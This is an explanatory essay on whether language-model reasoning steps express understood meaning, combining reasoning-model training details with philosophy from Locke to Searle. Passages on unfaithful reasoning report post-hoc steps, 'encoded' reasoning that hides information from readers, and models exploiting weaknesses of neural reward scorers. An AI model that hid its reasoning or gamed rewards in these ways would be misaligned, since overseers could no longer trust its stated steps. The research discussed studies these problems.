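# Whether language model reasoning reflects understood meaning or conditioned responses to tokens

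## What a language model does when it writes out its steps

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, and these steps look much like the working a pupil shows in an exam. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model uses the steps for what they mean or whether training has merely linked certain strings of text to others.

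The example throughout is a short arithmetic problem. Three boxes hold 12 eggs each, and 5 eggs break. How many are left? A model typically writes the step "3 × 12 = 36" and then gives the answer, 31.

### Tokens, probabilities and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as P(token i | token 1, token 2, …, token i − 1), where the upright bar means "given". After "To be or not to", a model might give the highest probability to "be". In the first and longest phase of training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a real piece of text. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to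 make the real token slightly more probable, and repeats the process on up to trillions of words.

Nearly all such models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it". The numbers inside the network at any moment are its internal state, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the state at the top of the stack.

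One pass through the layers produces one token. To get a sentence, the software picks a token (often the most probable), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. On the egg problem, the model first computes P(next token | question), then P(next token | question, "3"), and so on until the whole line "3 × 12 = 36" is part of its input.

This loop means that the written step can affect the answer. When the model produces 31, it can attend to the token "36" as well as the question. But the question already contains 3, 12 and 5, which are enough to compute 31 without the step. Millière and Buckner contrast this with a person working on a scratchpad, for whom each line is a key input to the next. A language model need not depend on its written steps in this way, although theoretical work has identified long serial problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass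 without them.

### From a prompting trick to reasoning models

Writing out steps became widely known as a prompting technique. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solve many more problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples. In one example, which resembles the egg problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the sample solution calculates the 6 new balls before adding them to the 5. With eight such examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, achieved the best result then known on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

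Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations of the gain. Extra tokens might help simply because they give the network more passes in which to compute, so the team had a model write a row of dots instead of steps. Or the worked examples might only help the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case steps should help just as much after the answer, so the team also tried placing them there. Neither variant did noticeably better than using no steps.

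In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out steps without any such prompting. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this to reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first try, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Such models are now called reasoning models. OpenAI chose to show users only the model's own summary of its steps, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold the raw text. Outsiders studying the steps therefore work largely with openly released models, which are often smaller.

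One of those came with its recipe. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which goes like this. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A simple rule checks each final answer against the known one (or, for programming problems, runs the code against tests), and another rule checks that the steps and the answer stand between the right markers. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward, r, with those of its group:

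advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. Suppose, ignoring the markers, that 12 of 16 attempts at the egg problem end in 31. The mean reward is 0.75, and each right attempt gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The attempt "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 5 = 31" contains two errors that cancel out, but it gets the same 0.58 as a flawless one.

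The developers deliberately left the steps unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its steps grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became common in them. The steps also mixed English and Chinese, which the reward did not discourage. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance, and a safety score that covers both the steps and the answer.

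Some training schemes score the reasoning itself. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes reward models that assess intermediate steps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such "process rewards" alongside methods that score only the outcome. DeepSeek's developers avoided process rewards for reasoning tasks because, in their experience, a model under heavy training learns to exploit the weaknesses of a neural-network scorer.

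Rewarding only the final answer may still favour good steps indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short proof for the group method above in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the chance that an attempt with correct steps ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an attempt with faulty steps does. If α is greater than β, attempts with correct steps have a positive advantage on average and those with faulty steps a negative one, so training makes correct steps more common. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and half of all attempts have correct steps, the mean reward is 0.6. Attempts with correct steps then average 0.3 above the mean, and those with faulty steps 0.3 below it.

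The assumption is reasonable, and an older check by hand lends it some support. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers from LaMDA, a Google model, and found the steps sound in all but two. In 50 wrong answers, every set of steps had some flaw, though often a small one. However, the proof covers only whether the steps are correct, and the model may not use a correct step. The reward also favours correct steps less as α and β approach each other. A model that can do the egg problem without any working will get to 31 about as often after a bad line as after a good one, so the reward will do little to favour the good line.

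In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its answers. They measured how much the written steps mattered by cutting them off at successive points and recording how much the probability of the final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the steps mattered less after training than before. On tasks where the steps ended up mattering little, a copy of the model that learned to answer directly improved about as much. The steps reliably became more important only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A little prior training on good worked solutions countered the decline, as did an added reward for steps that matter. The experiment shows that rewarding answers can raise scores while the steps lose influence,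 though a model this small is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful steps, meaning steps that correctly report what led to the answer.

### Two senses of "conditioned"

A model's output is by construction conditioned on the tokens before it, but this doesn't establish that its steps are conditioned responses, because "conditioned" is used in two senses. In the first, it means that the output depends on the earlier tokens. A conditioned response is a learned reaction to a stimulus that doesn't require understanding what the stimulus means.

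In probability theory, to condition on something is to take it as given. P(31 | question, "3 × 12 = 36") is the probability of the answer 31 given the question and that line. Any source of answers has such a probability. For a class of ten-year-olds, a teacher could estimate it by counting how many pupils write 31 after that line. In the psychology of learning, a conditioned response is a reaction that training has attached to the form of a stimulus, regardless of its meaning, as when a dog salivates at a bell. A child drilled enough can say "thirty-six" on hearing "three twelves" without being able to count out that many eggs. Philosophers contrasted such responses with understanding long before language models existed.

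A conditional probability specifies how likely each output is given an input, but not how the output is computed. A stored list of questions and answers could produce 31, and so could a procedure that multiplies and subtracts. On this one problem, their probabilities would be identical. The fact that a model computes P(next token | previous tokens) is therefore not evidence for or against the view that its responses are habits attached to tokens.

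Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because it was trained to minimise errors in predicting the next token. They argue that people who reason this way overlook the later phases of training, which optimise the model for other things, such as following instructions. Such people also, in their view, mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

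Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate the first mistake with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker began to sell and develop it as one, with colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and, as far as they can tell, never reworked the basic product for anything else. In their view, language models resemble Play-Doh because developers further train them to answer questions and give advice. They also ask why anyone who calls a model "just a token predictor" should stop the reduction there. At a lower level the same system just multiplies numbers, and nobody thinks that this settles what it can do.

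Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) takes the other side on the wording, maintaining that what a language model does, as a matter of engineering, is predict the next token. Yet he finds it remarkable that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems absent from the training data, even if unreliably, and he denies that the model pastes together fragments of old text. The two sides disagree about whether to say that a model "just" predicts the next token, but they agree that predicting tokens doesn't rule out solving problems.

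The newer training gives reasoning models a great deal of reward for right responses, which is how people condition animals. The critic therefore has a better argument here, since this training is closer to habit formation than plain prediction is. But schoolchildren also get marks for right answers, and a parent can't tell from good marks alone whether a child worked the sums out or learned them by rote.

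Rejecting the fallacy does not show that models understand what they write. Grzankowski and colleagues don't address that question, except to remark that a next-word predictor could in principle use meanings. Millière and Buckner grant that the training objective and data plausibly limit what a model can learn, but they argue that a description of the training seldom settles the question and that researchers have to examine the trained model.

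### What the step might be doing

In the egg problem, such an examination has to show what the line "3 × 12 = 36" contributes to the answer 31. There are three possibilities.

The step may have no effect on the answer. In that case, the model would still answer 31 if the line were deleted or changed, because it gets the answer from the question alone. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called post-hoc reasoning, in which the model reaches its answer before the steps or early in them and works backward from that answer in the rest of the text.

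The step may also affect the answer through something other than its ordinary meaning. The same paper distinguishes two ways this could happen. In "internalised" reasoning, the network does useful computation during the passes in which it writes the steps, but the words don't express that computation. Another line of similar length might then work as well as the multiplication. In "encoded" reasoning, the words carry information by a convention other than their ordinary meaning, as in a code. Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots, which are a crude test for internalised reasoning, and found no benefit. But Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable steps.

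The step may instead affect the answer through its content. In that case, the model takes the number of eggs, 36, from the line and subtracts 5. If an experimenter changes the line to "3 × 12 = 46", the answer should become 41.

These possibilities apply to individual steps by a particular model on a particular problem. A kind of line that doesn't affect the answer to a problem about three boxes of eggs may be necessary in a forty-line proof, and a single written solution may contain lines of every kind.

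If the answer does change to 41 to match the altered line, it depends on that line, but that doesn't settle whether the model understands the step. A pocket calculator also subtracts 5 from whatever number it holds, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic or knows that the numbers stand for eggs. Someone can also understand a step without relying on it. A student who understands the problem may see at once that 31 eggs are left and write "3 × 12 = 36" only because the teacher wants to see the working.

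## Understanding words and merely responding to sounds

### Parrots and blind thoughts

Long before computers, philosophers asked whether a speaker who produces the right words also understands them, and the parrot was their stock example. John Locke, in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), observed that people can teach parrots to pronounce words clearly, but the birds have no language because they lack ideas for the words to stand for. For Locke, an idea is whatever is before the mind when it thinks, and a word directly signifies an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. A child who has noticed only the colour of gold means "shining yellow" by the word, and will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold too. Someone who also knows that gold is heavy and melts means more by the same word.

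Locke wrote that we learn many words before we have the ideas that belong to them, so adults as well as children speak several words "no otherwise than parrots do", simply because they are used to the sounds. The charge applies to particular words, so a pupil can know what "eggs" means and still recite "three twelves are thirty-six" as mere sound. It is also hard to prove, because by Locke's own account nobody can see another person's ideas.

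The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied around 1704 in *New Essays on Human Understanding*. He agreed that people often reason in words while the things they are talking about are virtually absent from their minds, and he called this "blind" thought. But he thought it useful, since replacing every term with its definition would take too long.

Leibniz had already explained blind thinking in a short essay of 1684, *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*. When he thinks about a polygon with a thousand equal sides, he uses the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" instead of thinking through their meanings, which he remembers that he knows. Algebra and arithmetic work like this, and he thought nearly all other thinking does too. Most people who write "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem are thinking blindly in this sense, since they don't picture 36 eggs. Leibniz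 allowed that such a thinker still has "understanding of a sort".

Blind reasoning can also be valid. Leibniz held that a sound argument must reach its conclusion by virtue of its form, as any correct calculation does. *Leibniz and the Mechanization of Thought* connects this side of his work, including his designs for calculating machines, with the modern idea that reasoning consists of orderly transitions between symbols, which a mechanism could carry out.

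However, the thinker in these examples ignores the signs' meaning only temporarily. He knows, or at least believes, that he could explain them if he had to. A pocket calculator follows the same rules and can't explain anything. So Leibniz gives good reason to think that a reasoner needn't attend to the meaning of every step, but he doesn't show that using signs that never meant anything to the user can amount to understanding.

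He also saw a danger in it. People easily talk about "the fastest motion", but the phrase contains a contradiction. If a wheel turned at the fastest possible speed, the end of a spoke extending beyond the rim would move even faster. Only someone who thinks through what the words mean will notice this. The egg problem has a similar trap if 40 eggs break instead of 5. The arithmetic in "36 − 40 = −4" is correct, but a person who remembers that the numbers are counts of eggs will see that something has gone wrong.

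Leibniz reserved the word "parroting" (*psittacisme* in French) for a narrower case, in which words have no live thought behind them and so don't move the person who says them. For example, people tell themselves that virtue is better than pleasure and then choose pleasure anyway. The sign of parroting here is that the words don't change what people do, just as removing an idle reasoning step doesn't change the answer. As a remedy, Leibniz recommended deciding once and for all to follow what reason has found, and sticking to it even when the findings are only words in the mind. Blind thoughts can therefore govern conduct, so Leibniz already treated whether words have an effect as separate from whether the speaker is thinking about what they mean.

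Leibniz thought that non-human animals do not reason. An animal that has seen one thing follow another expects the same sequence in any case that looks similar, which he called "only a shadow of reasoning". The expectation is often correct, but the animal doesn't know whether the same reasons apply in the new case, so people can easily trap it. Leibniz thought that people who rely on experience alone make the same mistake. Someone who had seen day follow night every twenty-four hours, and took this for a universal rule, would be wrong near the North Pole.

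### Skinner's account of speech and Chomsky's objections

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain human speech as the product of training. His model was a rat that presses a bar more often because food has followed the pressing, rather than a dog that salivates at a bell. He called the food a reinforcement, and he thought that listeners' reactions reinforce speech in much the same way.

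Skinner classified utterances by what controls them. When a thirsty child says "water", thirst controls the word, and getting water has reinforced it. When someone sees a fox and says "fox", the animal controls the word. When a pupil hears "two plus two" and says "four", the words the pupil heard control the answer. Skinner called this last type an "intraverbal" response. In his scheme, "3 × 12 = 36" would also be intraverbal. Because he held that speakers respond to their own speech as well, the "36" could then prompt "31".

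Skinner held that the meaning of an utterance lies entirely in the circumstances that control it, so he would have refused to choose between understanding "thirty-six" and having a trained response to it. A person who understands the word has many such responses, such as counting out 36 eggs, answering questions, and objecting when someone hands her 35, while a parrot has only one.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's book in a long review in 1959. He mainly objected that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. A psychologist who trains a rat knows what the stimulus is because she switches on the light herself. But if a man looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the picture control the response. The man might just as well have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or reminded him of a camping trip, and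 a follower of Skinner would name a suitable stimulus after hearing each remark. Because this kind of explanation can fit any remark, it predicts nothing. Names also fit the scheme poorly, since Chomsky had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having met the man or seen the city.

Chomsky also criticized Skinner's use of "reinforcement". Skinner held that speakers could reinforce themselves and that writers could be reinforced by readers not yet born. Chomsky replied that the word then meant little more than that people say things they like or hope to say. He added that, if Skinner were right about threats, nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" without a history of being killed. He also argued that children acquire a grammar quickly, without careful correction from adults, and understand new sentences that do not physically resemble familiar ones. He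 inferred that children must already have some powerful capacity for handling data, which Skinner's theory did not address.

The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied in 1970 that Chomsky had attributed other behaviourists' doctrines to Skinner, and that extending laboratory principles to speech was a hypothesis nobody had yet tested. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't answer the example of the painting, because a hypothesis isn't ready for testing if it identifies the stimulus only after the person has spoken.

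Language models show that training on text can produce new grammatical sentences, though we don't yet know what the training has built inside the network. Their fluency doesn't vindicate Skinner about children, who hear only a tiny fraction as much language as a model is trained on. Chomsky's complaint that stimuli can't be identified has less force for models, because an experimenter knows exactly what text a model received and can change it. Someone who calls "3 × 12 = 36" a conditioned response can therefore predict which changes to the line should alter the answer. For example, if the digits "36" trigger "31" merely as a familiar string, then replacing them with "three dozen" should make the model less likely to answer "31".

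### Wittgenstein on reading

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what separates a person who is following the written signs from one who merely produces the right sounds. His example, which begins in section 156, is reading aloud, and for his purposes a person can read a text without understanding any of it. Most of his discussion consists of failed attempts to state the difference, even in this simple case.

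A practised reader looks at a newspaper and says the words. A beginner spells some words out, guesses others from the context and perhaps knows part of the passage by heart. When he recites that part, the teacher says that he isn't really reading. Yet the same thing may be going on in both readers' minds as they say any single word, so the difference may not be the special conscious act we are inclined to look for. Wittgenstein also considered the suggestion that the difference lies in the brain, in one mechanism for reading and another for pretending. He answered that, as things stood, such mechanisms were hypotheses designed to explain what we observe, and that nobody learns or applies the word "reading" by inspecting them.

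Wittgenstein then imagined a teacher who trains people to serve as reading machines. The teacher shows an untrained pupil written words, and the pupil makes sounds that occasionally happen to be right. When a bystander hears a correct one and says, "He's reading", the teacher replies that it was an accident. But if the pupil keeps getting the next words right, the teacher eventually says that he can read. The question is then whether the pupil was already reading that first word or only began to read later. Wittgenstein thought that this has no answer unless someone stipulates one, for instance that the first word a pupil reads is the first in a run of fifty correct ones. The pupil's behaviour changed over a stretch of time, and such a change needn't have a first word.

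Wittgenstein argued that the feeling of reading doesn't settle whether someone is reading. A man who memorizes a Russian sentence to impress a friend, and recites it while looking at the printed Cyrillic, knows that he is cheating, and it feels different from reading. But suppose a drug makes a fluent reader feel that she is reciting from memory when she reads a text she has never seen. Few people would conclude that she isn't reading. Now suppose a drugged man looks at marks that belong to no alphabet and speaks as if he were reading them, with all the right sensations. Whether he is reading seems doubtful until he is tested further. Suppose he takes a row of marks for the letters of "above", then reads the same marks in reverse as E, V, O, B, A, and always keeps to the same values. We start to think that he has made up an alphabet and is reading by it, because he treats the marks consistently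 in new arrangements.

A more promising answer is that the reader derives the sounds from the letters by a rule. Wittgenstein tested this idea on someone who uses a table to copy print into handwriting. If the copier always writes the letter after the one the table gives, he is still deriving, by a shifted rule. But he might change the shift at every letter, and then change the way he changes it. Eventually he is just writing what he likes, but there is no sharp boundary between that and following a rule. Wittgenstein compared looking for what deriving really consists in to pulling the leaves off an artichoke to find the real artichoke.

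He found the same variety in being guided. A partner can lead someone in a dance, a policeman can drag someone along against his will, and a walker can follow a path wherever it goes. No single experience is common to all of these. Similarly, if someone says the numbers from one to twelve and then reads them off a clock dial, the sounds are the same, and it is surprisingly hard to say what the person did the second time that made it reading.

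Wittgenstein still accepted that people distinguish reading from reciting all the time, by looking at how someone learned, what else he can do and what happens when the text changes. He criticized the assumption that reading must involve one hidden ingredient, present at every word. He also thought that we feel the letters influencing us when we read, but he objected to treating that feeling as knowledge of a cause, since we establish causes by experiment.

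Wittgenstein contrasted living reading machines with a mechanical one. Someone could sensibly say that the mechanical one began to read when certain parts had been joined by wires, and that a particular word was the first it read. A language model is a mechanism of that sort, and researchers can examine its wiring and compare copies saved at different points in training. They might find when a circuit for multiplication begins to drive the output. But they would still have to decide which circuits count as multiplying, and they can do so only by looking at what those circuits do across many different problems.

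### Saying a step and meaning it

Wittgenstein returned to the idea of a hidden ingredient in section 510, where he invited the reader to say "It's cold here" and mean "It's warm here", and asked what one does to manage it. Most people who try it say the words while thinking of warmth, or use an ironic tone, and neither seems to be enough. But two friends who had agreed beforehand to swap the words "cold" and "warm" could do it easily. Their agreement would change how they use the words, what counts as a mistake and how the other person should respond.

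Wittgenstein argued against the same view in an earlier remark, section 332. He asked the reader to say a sentence with understanding, and then to do only what accompanied it, without the sentence. Nothing recognisable as the thought remains. He concluded that thinking what one says isn't a second process alongside the speech.

This contrast can also apply to a language model's written steps. Suppose a model writes the line "3 × 12 = 36" and then answers 31. It would merely *say* the line if it had already settled on 31 and wrote the line as decoration, and *think* the line if it reasoned through that step to reach the answer. Deleting the line and checking whether the answer changes seems like a natural way to tell which the model did.

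The analogy is helpful up to a point, because it directs attention to what the model does with the line rather than how thoughtful it sounds. But deleting the line is not a reliable test of whether it was meant. The answer may change only because the model needed the extra passes through the network. An unchanged answer does not show that the line was empty either, since a woman can remark that it is cold, mean it, and carry on with her work.

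"Merely saying" also suggests that meaning the line would add something behind it, a picture Wittgenstein wrote these passages to oppose. On his view, it would make more sense to examine how the model uses the line "3 × 12 = 36" in general. We could test whether it gets 41 when the line reads "3 × 12 = 46", and whether it gets the original answer from "three boxes of a dozen make three dozen". We could also test whether it can identify what the 36 counts, and whether it flags an error if the next line treats the boxes as empty. Rewording would also help to expose a private code, since the code would presumably break when ordinary synonyms replace the words that carry it. But a failure after rewording wouldn't prove that there was a private code, since a person who divides easily with Arabic numerals may also get stuck when the same problem is written in Roman ones.

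### Patterns, rules and reasons

If use makes the difference, we still need to explain what makes a use correct. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars showed in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) that explaining it by saying speakers follow rules leads to a regress if learning a language means learning to obey its rules. Obeying a rule requires understanding it, and a rule is itself a sentence, so the learner would need to know another language in which to understand the rule, and a further language for the rules of that one.

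Learning a language takes more than conforming to its rules in the way a stone conforms to the law of falling bodies, since a child's random babble might happen to match the grammar of some language. Sellars looked for something between merely conforming to rules and deliberately following them, and found his example in the dance by which a bee shows other bees where the flowers are. The bee has no idea of the dance as a whole and isn't trying to follow its rules. But each wiggle happens *because of* the pattern, since bees whose movements fitted it found more food and left more offspring. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour, and he thought that children's early speech was another example, with training in the place of evolution.

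He later explained the training by distinguishing what ought to be from what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but the duty to make sure it does falls on whoever looks after it, not on the clock. In the same way, a child ought to be disposed to say "red" when she sees something red in daylight. Her parents understand this rule and act on it by praising and correcting her. She comes to satisfy it long before she can understand it. Once she learns to criticise her own speech and that of others, she can obey the rule as well as satisfy it.

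By this standard, when a language model writes "3 × 12 = 36", the line probably does not conform to the rules of arithmetic merely by accident. The people who wrote its training text mostly followed those rules, and training made the model's output resemble theirs, so the line plausibly appears because of the pattern. But rewarding right answers enforces only part of that pattern, since a training scheme like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero checks the final answer and not the lines leading to it. And even if a line is pattern-governed, the model did not write it because it recognised a rule and saw that the line was right.

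Sellars thought that knowledge requires being able to justify what one says. A thermometer responds reliably to temperature, but someone who reports a temperature has a claim to authority and can defend it. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons".

Robert Brandom, building on Sellars, gave the point its best-known form in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later books. Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a human observer says the same words just as reliably. Reliable response can't be what gives the human's words their content, since iron also responds reliably to damp air by rusting. Brandom located the difference in the inferences that the observer can draw and the parrot can't. She knows that red things are coloured, that whatever is scarlet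 is red, and that a thing that is red all over isn't green.

Many of these inferences depend on what the words mean rather than on logical form. A competent speaker infers from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. On Brandom's account, understanding "west" is largely being able to make such inferences. Likewise, someone who understands "there are 36 eggs" can infer that there are more than 30 and that the eggs will fill three boxes of a dozen, and will reject the claim that there are exactly 35.

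A chatbot does far better than a parrot on this part of the test. It will usually write that a scarlet ball is coloured and isn't green, and it will draw the consequences about the eggs. But a sceptic can ask whether it differs from a parrot only in having learned more responses. A patient trainer could teach a parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red", then "not green", and so on through the dictionary. Skinner would have called each of these an intraverbal response. It isn't obvious at what point a collection of them becomes a grasp of the concept, just as it wasn't obvious which word the pupil read first.

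Brandom would reply that the inferences are more than dispositions to produce one sentence after another. A speaker who asserts "there are 36 eggs" takes on a commitment. Others may ask for her reasons, hold her to what follows from the claim and criticise her if she then claims that there are 35. Her commitments can differ from what she is disposed to say, because people overlook consequences of their own claims. It is harder to tell whether a language model can take on such commitments than whether it writes the right sentences. A model may withdraw "3 × 12 = 46" when a user objects, but if it withdraws "3 × 12 = 36" just as readily, it is reacting to the objection and not to the reasons for or against the claim.

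Brandom's account has problems too. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that if a word's meaning depends on all the inferences a speaker would draw with it, hardly any two people mean the same thing by any word. If it depends on only some of them, a defender of the theory has to say which ones. A model may draw the ordinary inferences from "36 eggs" but get unusual ones wrong, so whether we say it understands the phrase may depend on which inferences we count.

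### Block's lookup machine

If a system responds sensibly to anything that anyone might say to it, perhaps there is no further question about whether it understands. This is a version of the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people infer intelligence from the claim that language models have passed the test, while others deny that the models are intelligent even if they have passed, in line with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese-room argument.

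Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that passes the Turing test but, in Block's view, has no intelligence. A conversation of fixed length, say an hour, can contain only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one and types the next sentence in it, B. The judge replies with C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and types the next sentence from one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

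Such a machine could solve the egg problem, show its working, answer questions about the working and apologise for a slip. It would draw every inference that Brandom's observer draws, but it would never multiply anything. Block said that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who compiled the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. His claim is about what intelligence consists in, so good conversation can still be strong evidence of intelligence.

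Critics correctly object that nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 470 different texts of just 100 tokens. Even with only ten sensible choices at each token, there would be 10 to the power of 100, while the observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Block granted that the machine is physically impossible, but his argument needs only that it is conceivable. Anyone who accepts that it is conceivable but wouldn't call it intelligent has to accept that intelligence requires more than producing the right output.

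A network with, say, a trillion weights can't contain Block's list, so an actual language model must produce most of its replies by some more compact means. This is a real argument against the crudest suspicion about such models, that they only look up stored replies, but it doesn't show what those means are. The model might use a general procedure for multiplication, or a large collection of shortcuts that work on familiar types of problem and fail on others. It may also have simply memorised "3 × 12 = 36", as many people have. Recalling a product from memory doesn't rule out reasoning about eggs, so the objection to Block's machine is that it retrieves the reasoning as well as the product.

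### Five criteria for understanding a step

These authors did not all describe the same requirement. The table applies their criteria to a person or model that writes "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem.

| Criterion | What the writer of the line needs | A case that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas behind the words (Locke; in a weaker form Leibniz) | Ideas of the numbers and the eggs, or the ability to recall them when necessary | A pupil who recites the line and can't say what the 36 counts |
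| Guidance by a rule (Wittgenstein, Sellars) | A practice of multiplying that also yields 48 when there are four boxes | A pupil who writes 36 whatever the number of boxes |
| Inferential connections (Brandom) | A grasp of what follows from the line and what conflicts with it | A parrot that squawks the line and can do nothing further with it |
| Answerability to norms (Sellars, Brandom) | A standing as someone who has made a claim and can defend or correct it | A thermometer, which is accurate or inaccurate but makes no claims |
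| The right internal process (Block) | A way of producing the line and its consequences other than retrieving a whole stored conversation | The lookup machine |

A single case can meet one criterion and miss another. A calculator multiplies by a general procedure but has no ideas of eggs. Block's machine would give every reply needed to pass a test of inferential connections, but only by looking it up. Experiments can also settle some criteria more fully than others. Changing the number of boxes gives direct evidence about whether a rule guides the answer, and examining the network gives evidence about the internal process. Experiments on the network alone couldn't settle answerability, because it depends partly on how other people treat the speaker's claims.

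## The view that a language model's words mean nothing to it

When a language model writes "3 × 12 = 36" in the egg problem, a reader takes the line to be about eggs. Many philosophers and linguists hold that the line means nothing to the model, which has only ever processed patterns of tokens. If they are right, adding more lines, such as "36 − 5 = 31", won't make the model understand what it wrote, though it might make the answer more accurate.

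Sceptics of this kind disagree about whether a model's output has any meaning. A sceptic may compare the output to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of "3 × 12 = 36". The marks mean nothing, although a passer-by can read a meaning into them. Another sceptic may only compare the model to a photocopier that copies the same line from a child's homework. The copy's meaning is borrowed from the original, and the child grasps that meaning but the photocopier doesn't. Either comparison is enough to deny that the model understands its steps. Someone who thinks that it does understand them has to show that it resembles the child, and showing that its output has a meaning isn't enough.

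### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside pass in more sheets. He chooses which characters to pass back using an English rulebook that identifies them only by their shapes. The people outside regard the sheets they pass in as questions about a story, and his replies as answers. With good enough rules, the answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

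A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their form, as the man in the room does. Since he can do this without understanding Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

The argument also applies to written steps. Suppose the egg problem arrives in Chinese, with the numbers written in characters. Following the rulebook, the man copies certain characters onto scraps of paper, looks up what to do with them, and writes some more. On one scrap he writes the characters for "three times twelve is thirty-six." He needs this scrap for the next step, and if someone altered it, he would give a different answer. Yet he doesn't know that it concerns eggs, or even numbers. On Searle's view, then, a step can be necessary for the answer without anyone in the room understanding it.

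Searle discussed a reply he had heard at Berkeley, now known as the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one component, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Searle thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology could find the systems reply plausible.

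The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Searle's answer needs the further premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can do it either. This is false in general. A woman's visual system works out distances from small differences between the images in her two eyes, even if she can't do the geometry herself. Similarly, the man who has memorised the rules might contain a process that understands Chinese but can't tell him so in English.

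Copeland's objection shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance alone, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands. The thought experiment is also a poor guide to intuition about language models, because it invites us to picture a clerk leafing through a book. That picture makes the man's ignorance vivid, though he contributes almost nothing to the choice of characters. It also hides the scale of the computation. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one operation a second, the man would spend more than 6,000 years on the first token.

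### Words that lead only to other words

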